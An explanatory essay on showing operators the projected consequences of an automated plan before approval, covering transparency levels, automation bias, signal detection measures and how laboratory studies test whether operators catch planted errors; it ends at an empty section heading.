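# Showing operators the consequences of an automated plan before they approve it

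## What an operator is asked to approve

Supervisory control is the branch of engineering that deals with people who oversee machines instead of working them by hand. In one common arrangement, the machine draws up a plan and nothing happens until a person accepts it. Pilots approve route changes this way, military operators approve missions for uninhabited vehicles, and users of AI software agents approve a list of steps before the agent carries them out. The person usually decides from a screen, so the decision depends heavily on what designers put there. One proposal is to add a consequence display, which shows the operator, before approval, what the plan will use, how long it will take and what will follow from it. People who see the consequences might catch more faulty plans, but they might also just approve more plans, both good and bad. Telling these results apart requires some care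 in defining what the operator is deciding.

### One proposal, shown three ways

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) reduced the operator's decision to a choice between two options in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a laboratory study from the University of Western Australia. Students sent one of two uninhabited vehicles to a search area. A decision aid called the Recommender labelled its recommended vehicle Plan A and the other Plan B, and students could accept Plan A or choose Plan B. The right choice depended on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily outsiders could spot the vehicle, each with a stated weight, and on weather and other conditions along the two routes. The Recommender was wrong on one mission in five.

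A simplified example with invented numbers shows what information the operator has. Suppose the choice is between an aircraft and a ground vehicle, and depends only on travel time, weighted 60%, and fuel, weighted 40%.

An operator who sees only a proposal to send the aircraft, with the options to accept or refuse, can judge it only by the system's past record. If the system has usually been right, the operator has the same good reason to accept on every mission, including those where the system is wrong.

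With travel time and fuel added, the operator can see that the aircraft needs 30 minutes and 40 litres, while the ground vehicle needs 42 minutes and 35 litres. The aircraft saves 12 minutes but uses five more litres, and the operator can check this trade against the weights. Time is weighted more heavily than fuel, so the aircraft looks like the right choice.

There is also a thunderstorm on the aircraft's route. After allowing for it, the display gives the aircraft 40 minutes and 46 litres, which is still two minutes quicker than the ground vehicle, whose route is clear and whose figures are unchanged. However, the system has added only 10 minutes for the storm, which the map marks as a 14-minute delay. The aircraft would actually take 44 minutes, so the operator should refuse the proposal because the ground vehicle is both quicker and more economical.

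*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) uses this error, 10 minutes in place of 14, to illustrate how the Recommender can fail in its version of the task. The Recommender can get the size of an effect wrong or leave a storm out of the calculation. An operator who compares the added minutes with the map will catch the error, but one who reads only that 40 is less than 42 will have a seemingly better reason to approve a bad plan than the proposal alone would have given.

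In this example, the litres are resource information and the minutes are timing information. The storm's effect on both is consequence information in the narrow sense, meaning a forecast of what will happen if the operator approves the plan. This forecast can be wrong in ways that a fuel gauge cannot, because it depends on a prediction about conditions outside the vehicle.

Participants in both studies had more information than the bare proposal above provides. They could always see the raw travel times, the fuel figures and the weather symbols on the map. The fuller display also showed which conditions the system had counted and how many minutes or units of fuel it had added for each. The studies therefore compared operators who did the calculations alone with operators who could also see the system's calculations.

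### Consent and exception

The operator in the example works under management by consent, in which the automation proposes an action but may not take it until the operator approves. An early example in airline cockpits is the Airbus A320, which will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot takes an enabling action. Under management by exception, the automation acts unless the operator stops it. A flight management system works this way when it follows its programmed route for hours and departs from it only when the crew enters a change.

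Management by exception is much older than computers. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), trace it to writers on factory management such as Frederick Taylor, who in 1911 wanted an assistant to go through the reports and point out the exceptions before the manager saw them. Computers later took over the assistant's job. Dekker and Woods put air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers through simulated incidents in a future airspace managed by exception. Controllers found it hard to justify stepping in early, when little had gone wrong, but if they waited, they had to take over a situation that was already deteriorating. Management by consent largely removes this timing problem, since the machine waits for an answer, and surveyed pilots tend to prefer it. However, the operator then has to decide on every plan, including the many that are fine.

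Engineers place both arrangements on a ten-level scale of automation that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. In the version Dekker and Woods print, level 1 leaves everything to the human supervisor. At levels 2 to 4, the machine offers a set of options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. At level 5, it executes its suggestion if the supervisor approves, which is management by consent. At level 6, the supervisor has a limited time to veto before the machine goes ahead, which is a form of management by exception. From level 7 upward, the machine acts first, and the levels differ in whether it informs the supervisor afterwards. At level 10, it decides everything and ignores the supervisor.

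If an operator stops paying attention, the plan is held up at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Level 5 gives this protection only as long as the operator actually decides whether to approve the plan. An operator who clicks "accept" out of habit is in effect managing by exception, even if the system was designed for management by consent.

Dekker and Woods object that the scale leaves out the mental work of deciding whether and when to intervene. It specifies who has authority at each level, but not what the operator needs to see to use that authority well.

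### What each level of transparency holds

The usual framework for what the operator sees comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) builds on engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. In the vehicle example, an operator perceives the storm symbol, understands that it lies on the aircraft's route, and projects that the aircraft will arrive late. Failure at any of these steps is enough for the operator to approve the faulty plan.

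Chen and colleagues define transparency as how much a display reveals about an automated system's plan, and they sort this information into three levels. Level 1 is the plan itself, with the system's current state and goals. Level 2 is the reasoning behind the plan and the constraints that shaped it. Level 3 is the projected outcome, with its likelihood of success and the uncertainty around it.

One example is a planner that would let one operator supervise several vehicles. Level 1 covers fuel on board, speed, altitude and the proposed route. One prototype draws the proposed route as a dashed line, which turns solid once the operator confirms it. Level 2 covers the rate of fuel consumption, the vehicle's range and the limits of its sensors, because these explain why the system chose one vehicle over another. Level 3 covers the time to complete the task, the probability of success and the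 system's own limitations, such as a weather report too old to rely on.

Resource information does not fit neatly into this scheme. Fuel on board is a fact about the present, but the fuel a plan will burn is both a reason for choosing a vehicle and a forecast. Chen and colleagues put the forecast under level 2 and suggest displaying it as an array of blocks that turns red where a new plan would take the vehicle below its refuelling line. A later Army report, *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019), lists a battery-charge display under level 3. Timing is also hard to classify. Time to complete is level 3 in the planner, but their examples of level 2 include a map on which the vehicles that would arrive soonest have the largest icons. A consequence display, as defined above, therefore draws on level 3 and part of level 2.

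Many of the experiments do not test the levels separately. Tatasciore and colleagues compared a display at roughly level 1 with one that added levels 2 and 3 together. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) made the same comparison with the same vehicle task. If people do better with the fuller display, the reasons, the forecast, or both may have helped them. Gegoff and colleagues came closer to isolating the forecast, since both of their groups had levels 1 and 2 and only one had level 3. But the material they added for level 3 was a breakdown of how the system had reached its scores, which could equally be called reasoning.

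The levels also do not have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues allow that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasons. In Endsley's account, by contrast, a person must understand the situation before projecting what will happen.

### Neighbouring designs

Like a consequence display, a bare "are you sure?" prompt comes between the proposal and the action, but it gives the operator no new information. The pause and second click allow another chance to think, but an operator who did not know about the storm before the prompt still does not know about it afterwards.

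An explanation of the machine's reasoning adds a different kind of information from a forecast. "The aircraft, because time carries 60% of the weight and the aircraft is quicker" is a level 2 statement. An operator can agree with all of it and still not know that the aircraft will return nearly empty. A forecast can be shown without any reasons, and it lets the operator compare the expected outcome with the purpose of the mission, which a sound-looking argument may not.

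Supporting information can also be shown without a recommendation. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues gave some participants both and others only the information, to avoid mistaking an effect of the advice for an effect of the display. An operator who gets no recommendation has nothing to approve and is choosing from scratch.

### Four ways a decision can turn out

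A plan is right or wrong, and the operator accepts or refuses it. Chen and colleagues label the four combinations with terms from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise.

| | Operator accepts | Operator refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Plan is right | Correct acceptance ("hit") | Wrongful refusal ("miss") |
| Plan is wrong | Wrongful acceptance ("false alarm") | Correct rejection |

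The borrowed labels can mislead because a "hit" here means approving a good plan, so a high hit rate doesn't show that operators catch errors. The rate of correct rejections measures that directly. Automation researchers also call wrongful acceptance misuse and wrongful refusal disuse. Chen and colleagues add a fifth case, in which the operator rightly overrides a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one. This can't happen when there are only two vehicles to choose from and one must be right, but in most real planning there are several possible wrong plans.

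One reason operators wrongly accept a recommendation is automation bias, which is the use of a machine's advice as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", in the definition that Tatasciore and colleagues cite. An operator who never looks at the map because the Recommender is usually right is showing automation bias, while one who studies the map and misjudges the storm has made an ordinary error. The bias can also affect how operators use a consequence display, because they can carefully check the recommendation against the forecast it shows without ever checking the forecast itself.

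A consequence display can raise agreement, speed or trust without raising the rate of correct rejection. In the first of the 2025 experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, 73 students accepted 88% of the right plans with the sparser display and 92% with the fuller one. Their rate of correct rejection did not change reliably, and what difference there was favoured the sparser display. They also became readier to agree with the Recommender in general. Since 80 of every hundred plans were right, they accepted about three more good plans per hundred with the fuller display and caught no more bad ones. Earlier experiments by the same group had found more accurate decisions with fuller displays, so this result is not conclusive. But it shows why a single accuracy score is not enough, and why researchers also separate sensitivity (how well a person tells right plans from wrong ones) from response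 bias (a general readiness to agree or disagree).

Speed and trust are even weaker evidence. Whether a quick approval helps or harms depends on the quality of the plan. Chen and colleagues say they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because a display that shows a system is unreliable should make its operator trust it less.

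## Why showing consequences could help, and why it could fail

An operator who receives only a proposed route has to work out its consequences. In the vehicle example, this means allowing for the storm and comparing the two vehicles' totals. A consequence display presents these results directly, so the operator has less to calculate but also fewer chances to notice a mistake in the calculations.

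### What the display could add

Showing consequences may not save operators effort, because the extra figures take time to read. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reason that more information could raise an operator's mental workload, but that an automated system should also be easier to judge when the operator can see the relevant information instead of having to infer it. They suggest that the outcome may depend on the design of the display as well as the amount of information. One display they describe, for a robotic squad member, shows the robot's current resources and how its actions will affect them later. A soldier who can see that forecast doesn't have to estimate a rate of use and multiply it by the hours remaining.

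The display also brings together facts that operators otherwise collect from several places, such as fuel from a gauge, weather from a report and the deadline from an earlier message. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) lists the failure to consider all available information, such as fuel state or weather, as one of two general causes of bad planning by pilots. A plan can also pass each check separately and still fail. For example, an aircraft may have enough fuel for the trip and reach the search area on time, but not have enough fuel left to wait out a storm before returning.

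A forecast also gives the operator something to compare with later events. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that the trouble with automated cockpits was poor feedback to the crew, not too much automation. He cited a captain's report of a fuel leak on a three-engine airliner. The second officer was feeding all three engines from tank 2, so the level in tank 3 should have stayed the same, but it was falling. He didn't know why, but he told the captain, who sent him to look at the wing. By the time the crew confirmed the leak, the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. The autopilot had been turning the control wheel to compensate, and neither pilot had noticed.

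The second officer caught the problem because he knew what the gauge ought to show. Few operators know what to expect from every part of a machine-made plan, and a consequence display could show them. Norman was writing about feedback during a flight, however, not approval beforehand. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) come closer to the approval decision in *How to make automated systems team players*. They ask for observability, meaning that people can see what the automation is doing and will do next, and for directability, meaning that people can redirect it when they see a need. An operator with only "accept" and "refuse" buttons has little directability. Seeing that the aircraft will return nearly empty is less useful if the operator can't ask for a shorter search.

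Another argument concerns trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in an uncertain situation where the person is vulnerable. It calls trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, and advises designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", partly by showing the automation's past performance and intermediate results. For plan approval, calibrating trust to the planner's average performance isn't enough. An operator who knows that a planner is right 80% of the time has perfectly calibrated trust but still doesn't know which plans are wrong. Information about each plan's consequences could let the operator's trust vary from one plan to the next.

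### Why operators may not use it to check

All of these benefits depend on the operator attending to the display. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed two problems that researchers had usually studied separately. Complacency is poor monitoring of automation, and it appears when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias, the use of a machine's advice in place of checking, also depends on attention, though it had looked more like a fault of judgment. An operator with several tasks takes attention away from the one that seems to need it least, which is usually the one a reliable machine is handling. The operator then doesn't examine evidence against the machine's advice, and so can't weigh it.

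Both problems affect experts as well as novices, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation. In studies that Lee and See review, people who only monitored automation detected almost all of its failures, while people who also had other tasks detected fewer. Researchers repeated the multiple-task experiment with highly experienced pilots, and later with rarer faults, and found the same pattern. Trust can make this worse over time, because people check a trusted system less often, see fewer of its occasional faults, and so come to trust it more.

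The fuel leak Norman describes shows that having information in view can help very little. The turned control wheel was in front of the pilots throughout. Norman later took part in an informal re-creation of the incident in a Boeing 727 simulator, and the second officer again missed the wheel's position, even though he had read the accident report. The wheel was a faint cue, and a large red fuel warning would have been more likely to be noticed. But if a display shows a dozen forecasts for every plan, most of them may also be easy to miss.

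A fuller display may also look more believable than it should. Lee and See report that people relied more on a system that pointed out targets when its images were more realistic, and that pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. They conclude that concrete, realistic presentation can raise trust by itself. Precise figures such as "40 minutes, 46 litres" are concrete in this sense, and they look carefully worked out even when they are wrong.

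In a 2025 experiment, Gegoff and colleagues compared a display that gave only a system's final scores with one that also showed how the system had reached them. Students rated their trust higher with the fuller display (2.57 against 2.14 on a five-point scale), although the system was equally reliable in both conditions. They were not reliably better at judging whether the system's information was accurate. The extra trust may still have been reasonable, since the students also found the fuller display easier to use.

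A recommendation can pull an operator's judgment towards it because people start from a suggested answer and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. An operator who already leans towards the aircraft may read the forecast for reasons to send it. In the same experiment, each student completed one block of missions with recommendations and another without. They correctly judged the accuracy of the system's information 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one. This difference is consistent with anchoring, but it is small. Students also chose the right vehicle more often with a recommendation, so it isn't clear that removing recommendations would help.

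### When checking is worth the effort

Gegoff and colleagues suggest instead that this small difference arises because people expect to gain more from studying information when nobody has given them an answer. On this view, an operator who doesn't check may be making a sensible choice about effort. Lee and See mention a similar idea, that operators may monitor as often as the effort required and the probability of failure justify.

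A simple rule captures the idea. Let p be the chance that the plan is wrong, q the chance that inspection reveals the fault if there is one, L the loss if the fault goes unnoticed, and C the cost of inspecting, in the same units as L. Inspection is worthwhile when

p × q × L > C.

The left side is the average loss that inspection avoids. The table applies the rule to invented numbers, with a loss of 100 for each fault that gets through.

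| Situation | p | q | Average loss avoided | C | Worth inspecting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse display | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Consequence display | 0.02 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | Yes |
| Consequence display, better planner | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1 | No |

With the sparse display, inspection is slow and finds only half of the faults, so the operator does better to approve plans without looking. The consequence display makes inspection faster and more likely to find faults, so it becomes worthwhile. But if engineers then improve the planner until only one plan in 200 is wrong, inspection is no longer worthwhile. Over 1,000 plans, it would cost 1,000 and save 450. An operator who correctly followed the rule of inspecting only when it saves more than it costs would approve all five faulty plans unchecked.

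Checking breaks even when the planner's error rate equals C / (q × L), which is 4% for the sparse display and about 1.1% for the consequence display. The choice of display therefore changes whether checking is worthwhile only when the error rate lies between those figures. Checking is worthwhile with either display above 4%, though the consequence display still helps the operator find more faults. If the error rate is below 1.1%, checking isn't worthwhile even with the consequence display. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe the same difficulty as an "automation conundrum", in which people become less likely to notice critical information and step in effectively as automation becomes more reliable.

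Inspection is worthwhile even with the better planner if a missed fault causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 100. It then avoids an average loss of 4.5, well above the loss of 1 from inspecting. A consequence display could therefore help an operator decide which plans to inspect by showing which ones would use up the last of the fuel or do something irreversible. This may be more useful than encouraging equal care with every plan.

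The rule does not account for good plans that a suspicious operator refuses. Suppose the operator refuses 5% of good plans when inspecting with the consequence display, and each of these mistakes causes a loss of 20. If 98% of plans are good, the average loss is 0.98 per plan. This reduces the benefit of inspection in the second row from 1.8 to 0.82, which is less than the cost of inspection. An increase in correct rejections may therefore not be worthwhile if the operator is simply refusing more plans overall, including good ones.

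Operators also have to guess p, q and L. A display that looks authoritative may lower their guess at p without changing the planner's actual error rate, and they will then check too little even if they apply the rule perfectly. Their own interests can also distort the choice, because they bear C immediately, in time and attention, while someone else may bear most of L.

### Which faults a forecast can expose

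The chance that inspection reveals a fault depends heavily on where the fault lies. Olson separates errors people make in planning, in instructing the automation, and in monitoring it. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes a similar "goal-plan-execution gap" between what users ask an AI agent to do and what it does. A plan can serve the wrong goal, rest on wrong facts or arithmetic, or be correct as written but go wrong when the machine carries it out.

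An accurate forecast is most useful when the automation is set to do something the operator does not intend. Olson describes an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in January 1992. The crew meant to program a descent at an angle of 3.0 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode and executed the entry as a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, which is far steeper. An accurate drawing of the flight path would have shown the aircraft reaching the ground miles short of the runway, which a pilot could recognize as wrong without understanding autopilot modes.

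A forecast can also help operators discover a mistake earlier. Olson notes that a crew may enter navigation data before leaving the gate and see no effect from a mistake until many hours into the flight. A map of the whole route could show the resulting detour while the aircraft is still parked. This works only if the display includes the outcome the operator cares about. If the problem with a route is the noise it causes over a village, even accurate forecasts of time and fuel will not reveal it.

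When the system misses a fact or miscalculates, the error is harder to expose because it affects the forecast as well as the plan. The operator can notice it only by using another source, such as a map, a colleague's report or experience of similar trips. Students in the vehicle experiments could check the system's figures against the map, but operators outside the laboratory may have no second source, or may need to leave the approval screen to find one.

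A forecast shown before approval cannot reveal that the machine will later depart from the plan. The aircraft's engine may lose power, or a software agent may delete the wrong folder after proposing to delete the right one. In either case, the operator was right to approve the plan, and reading it more carefully would not have prevented the fault. The forecast can still help if it stays on the screen during the task, because the operator can compare the planned fuel with the actual fuel, much as the second officer did with tank 3. The operator is then monitoring the task and needs a way to stop the machine after approval.

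### When the forecast repeats the planner's mistake

Suppose the planner in the vehicle example doesn't account for the storm at all. It recommends the aircraft because it calculates a trip of 30 minutes, 12 minutes shorter than the ground vehicle's. The flight will actually take 44 minutes, two minutes longer than the ground trip. The display uses the same calculation as the planner, so it also shows 30 minutes. An operator who compares the recommendation with the displayed time will find that they agree, but this doesn't confirm the recommendation, because both leave out the storm.

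The way planners choose makes this worse. A planner recommends the option with the best forecast, so its errors matter only when they change which option ranks first. If it overestimates the storm's delay at 18 minutes instead of 14, it forecasts 48 minutes for the aircraft and recommends the ground vehicle, which is the right choice anyway. If it underestimates the delay at 10 minutes, it forecasts 40 and wrongly recommends the aircraft. So whenever an error leads to a bad plan, the forecast makes that plan look better than the alternative, and the operator sees the most misleading forecasts when a check matters most.

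For these faults, q is close to zero if the operator looks only at the forecast. The average loss avoided is then also close to zero, so the inspection is not worthwhile, however quick it is. It may even do harm by making the operator more confident in a bad plan.

Operators are more likely to catch an error in a forecast if they can see how it was calculated, because they can then compare each adjustment with the map instead of seeing only the total. This is a practical reason for Lee and See's advice to reveal intermediate results, and it means that operators may need the reasons behind a plan to catch an error in its projected outcome. A separate program could also compute the forecast, but it would have to use separate data, because two programs that rely on the same outdated weather report will make the same mistake.

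Designers can also tell operators that the forecast is fallible. Lee and See describe pilots who used an only partly reliable display of predicted aircraft movements. Knowing its limits helped them divide their attention sensibly between the predictions and the raw data. This too works only if operators have access to the raw data.

### What the arguments predict

If a consequence display mainly helps operators understand plans, they should accept more good plans and reject more bad ones. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell good plans from bad ones, would rise. If it mainly makes the automation look credible, they should accept more plans of both kinds. Their response bias would shift towards agreement, and their sensitivity would stay about the same.

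Showing consequences can both improve operators' understanding of a plan and make them readier to agree with it. Better understanding would raise the rate of correct rejections and greater readiness to agree would lower it, so the rate might not change. Both effects would increase correct acceptances. Tatasciore and colleagues found an unchanged rate of correct rejection in their first 2025 experiment, which could therefore mean that the display did not improve understanding or that its two effects cancelled out.

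The type of fault in the plan should matter as much as the type of display. An accurate forecast should help people catch more plans that pursue the wrong goal. It should help them catch missed facts and calculation errors only if they also have an independent source and enough time to consult it. For calculation errors, a breakdown should help more than a total alone. If the forecast repeats the planner's mistake and people have nothing to compare it with, they will probably do no better than if they saw only the plan, and may do worse.

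Competing tasks should weaken any benefit, because inspecting a plan takes time from other work. A very reliable planner should weaken it too, because an inspection is less likely to find an error. Participants in an experiment where one plan in five is wrong have much more reason to check than operators who see one wrong plan in 200. Even a large improvement in the laboratory could therefore shrink to almost nothing at work, with the same display and equally skilled operators.

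## How experiments measure whether errors are caught

To test these predictions, researchers need to know which plans are faulty. Outside the laboratory this is often unclear. Nobody carries out a refused plan, so nobody learns whether it would have failed, and an approved bad plan may do no visible harm. Experimenters therefore write the plans themselves, plant an error in a known share of them, and count how many faulty plans people refuse with each display.

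### Planting errors in a run of plans

In the first 2025 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, which followed the usual steps, each student watched a 25-minute presentation on choosing a vehicle unaided, then practised on 20 missions without the Recommender. This practice matters because people who can't do the task themselves can't check a machine's answer. A second presentation explained the Recommender and described it as highly reliable but not perfect.

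The students then judged 50 missions with the sparser display and 50 with the fuller one. The Recommender was wrong on ten of the 50 missions in each set. On each mission, students had up to 24 seconds to accept Plan A or choose Plan B, and the screen then showed whether the Recommender had been right and whether they had. Good choices increased a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars.

A fair comparison needs missions of equal difficulty. The researchers made sets of similar missions and rotated them, so that no set always appeared with the same display. An imbalance in difficulty can easily mislead. In *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024) simulated people who compared 24 pairs of fingerprints before and after a training course that had no effect. When just three of the later pairs were easy, the simulated group showed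 a statistically significant "improvement" more than half the time.

The planted errors in the vehicle task are all mistakes of fact or arithmetic, which students can check against the map on the same screen. The task doesn't test whether a forecast helps people notice that a plan serves the wrong goal. It also makes refusing a plan easy because Plan B is already available, whereas an operator at work may have to produce another one.

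Time limits can also make it unclear how many errors people caught. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, students had 25 seconds to answer, and the software recorded a missing answer as wrong. Students may therefore have run out of time on some of the faulty plans they failed to refuse.

### Errors that do no harm

Experimenters also plant harmless errors, which leave the recommended plan correct, to discourage students from choosing Plan B as soon as they find any mismatch between the display and the map. If every error in the display meant that the plan was wrong, this shortcut would work, and students wouldn't need to judge the plans.

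In the storm example, adding 10 minutes instead of 14 made the aircraft look quicker than the 42-minute ground trip when it was really slower. If the ground trip took 50 minutes, the same error would be harmless, because the aircraft would still be quicker and the operator should accept the plan. So a student has to work out whether the error changes the decision.

Tatasciore and colleagues put harmless errors into 10% of the missions on which the Recommender was right, or about four in every 40. This does little to deter students from refusing every plan that contains an error. A student who did so, and spotted every error, would refuse all ten wrong plans and only four of the 40 right ones, scoring 92%. The harmless errors do let researchers check for this shortcut, since anyone using it would refuse those four plans far more often than the other 36.

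On every mission, Gegoff and colleagues asked students which vehicle to send and whether the Recommender's information was accurate. A student could therefore report a harmless error and still accept the plan. The researchers counted an acceptance as a hit only if the student got both answers right, so their hit rate is stricter than the one in the other vehicle studies. A fuller display could raise it just by making harmless errors easier to spot. The accuracy question also reminds people to check the information every time, which an ordinary approval screen doesn't do.

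### Telling good judgment from readiness to agree

The simplest score is the percentage of correct decisions, but people who never check can still score well. Robson and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 1% of patients. A doctor who tells every patient that they are healthy is right 99% of the time but never finds a case. In the vehicle task, a student who accepted every plan would be right 80% of the time. Even so, one of the five early studies that Bhaskara (2017) reviewed in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* combined correct acceptances and correct rejections into a single rate.

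Signal detection theory separates sensitivity from response bias, which such a score combines. It assumes that each plan gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. Right plans tend to look sounder than wrong ones, but the impressions overlap, so the operator has to set a cutoff and accept the plans that look sounder than that. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impression of a right plan and that of a wrong one. Response bias, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between those averages.

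Researchers estimate both from two rates. H is the share of right plans that the operator accepts, and F is the share of wrong plans that the operator accepts. The rate of correct rejection is therefore 1 − F. The formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. An operator who accepts right and wrong plans equally often has a d′ of zero. A negative c means the operator is inclined to agree with the automation.

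Suppose an operator judges 40 right plans and 10 wrong ones with each display. With a sparse display, the operator accepts 35 of the right plans and refuses 7 of the wrong ones. H is 35/40, or 0.875, and F is 3/10, or 0.30. Since z(0.875) is 1.150 and z(0.30) is −0.524, d′ is 1.67 and c is −0.31. With a full display, the operator accepts 37 right plans and again refuses 7 wrong ones. With a third display, shown in the last column of the table, the operator catches one more error but accepts no more right plans.

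| | Sparse display | Full display | Third display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right plans accepted, of 40 | 35 | 37 | 35 |
| Wrong plans refused, of 10 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Correct decisions | 84% | 88% | 86% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.67 | 1.96 | 1.99 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.31 | −0.46 | −0.15 |

Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) shows which display helps the operator catch more errors. The full display raises accuracy from 84% to 88% and also raises d′, but the operator catches no more errors with it. The rise in d′ reflects a real improvement in telling right plans from wrong ones, because the operator accepts more right plans without accepting more wrong ones. With the third display, the operator does catch another error, yet d′ rises by about the same amount and accuracy is lower than with the full display.

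A negative c is not necessarily a mistake either, because agreeing is usually a good bet when four plans in five are right. An operator with the sparse display's d′ of 1.67 would be correct most often, about 86% of the time, with a c of about −0.83, but would then catch only half of the errors. A bonus based on the number of correct choices therefore rewards people for agreeing more readily. If one bad plan does more damage than several wrongful refusals, the best cutoff is stricter.

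The sign of c also depends on what the researchers call a signal. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes a cancer-screening experiment in which a hit means finding a cancer. If a vehicle study likewise treated a wrong plan as the signal, d′ would be unchanged but c would switch from negative to positive.

The formulas fail when someone accepts all or none of the plans of one kind, because z is infinite at 0 and 1. Tatasciore and colleagues use a standard correction, replacing a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of plans of that kind. If the numbers of right and wrong plans differ, so do the corrected rates for someone who accepts everything. A student who accepts all 50 plans shows no ability to tell right plans from wrong ones, but the corrected rates are 0.9875 for the right plans and 0.95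 for the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.60. A display that led a few students to accept every plan could therefore slightly raise their measured sensitivity.

### Too few faulty plans, and too many

Testing one person on ten faulty plans gives only a rough measure of how well they catch errors. Someone who catches 70% of errors in the long run will, in about three tests out of ten, catch either at most five or at least nine. Averaging over many people reduces this chance variation but doesn't eliminate it. With 73 students, it gives the average difference between two displays a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, even if all the students are equally able. An improvement of three or four points could easily go undetected.

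The rate of correct acceptance varies less by chance than the rate of correct rejection because it is based on 40 plans instead of ten. An experiment of this size is therefore better at detecting a rise in correct acceptances than an equal rise in correct rejections. When a study reports that only correct acceptances improved, part of the reason may be that it had too few faulty plans to detect a rise in correct rejections.

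If one plan in 200 were wrong, showing each person ten faulty plans would take 2,000 plans, or nearly 17 hours at 30 seconds each. Adding faulty plans shortens the experiment but moves the error rate even further from the rates at work. Robson and colleagues recommend equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs for measuring skill at fingerprint comparison. An equal split in a plan-approval experiment would make half the plans wrong, and few people would rely on such a planner. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* used one wrong plan in four, partly to keep the Recommender reliable enough for people to use and partly to collect enough errors to analyse.

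People miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The effect also appears among professionals. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that clinicians missed cancers when one case in a hundred was a cancer and they believed they were doing ordinary screening, but found them in a laboratory session where half of the cases were cancers.

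Much of this change seems to be a shift in the cutoff. In an experiment on checking identity cards, *You shall not pass* found that rarer fakes made people more willing to accept a card but did not reliably change d′. In plan approval, if a similar shift moved the operator with the full display from a c of −0.46 to −1 while d′ stayed at 1.96, the share of errors caught would fall from 70% to 49%. A laboratory rate of correct rejection therefore probably overestimates the rate in real work, even when the comparison between two displays is sound.

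### Displays that differ in more than one way

Fuller displays mix reasons with forecasts, and they usually also contain more information in total. In the five studies that Bhaskara reviewed, each higher level of transparency usually kept everything from the level below and added something. Better performance at a higher level could therefore come from the new content or from having more information of any kind, and worse performance could come from a misleading forecast or an overcrowded screen.

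The added content also varied at the third level, where three of the studies showed predicted outcomes, one showed the planner's uncertainties, and one showed how old a report was. Results for "high transparency" therefore can't simply be pooled as results for consequence displays. A cleaner design would show one group the plan with its forecast and another the plan with its reasons, in about the same screen space. A third group could see both.

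### Novices, practice and feedback

Most participants in the vehicle studies are students, who may differ from professionals in how often they catch errors. Robson and colleagues gave 44 fingerprint examiners and 44 untrained people the same kind of difficult comparisons. The examiners recognised 77% of matching prints and the novices 70%, but the examiners correctly rejected 88% of prints from different people and the novices only 48%. Comparing fingerprints is very different from reviewing mission plans, but the results suggest that a novice's rate of correct rejection is a poor guide to an expert's.

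The students were also still learning. Tatasciore and colleagues found that performance improved from the first block of missions to the last, and in their second experiment the fuller display reliably improved sensitivity only in the last block. Each student used every display, so the researchers varied the order. This stops practice from favouring one display on average, but students can still carry habits from one display to the next. If a full display takes practice to use well, a two-hour session may underestimate how much it could help someone who uses it every day.

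Feedback after every mission helps students learn faster how often the Recommender fails and what its failures look like. Real operators seldom get such prompt feedback, particularly about plans they refused. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used an AI agent to write short programs, some of which contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants resolved 28% of these defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first programs had really performed. The gain may come from the feedback or from practice, since everyone had both, but an experiment that supplies both after each plan may be testing people when they are most alert.

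### What workload, gaze and awareness add

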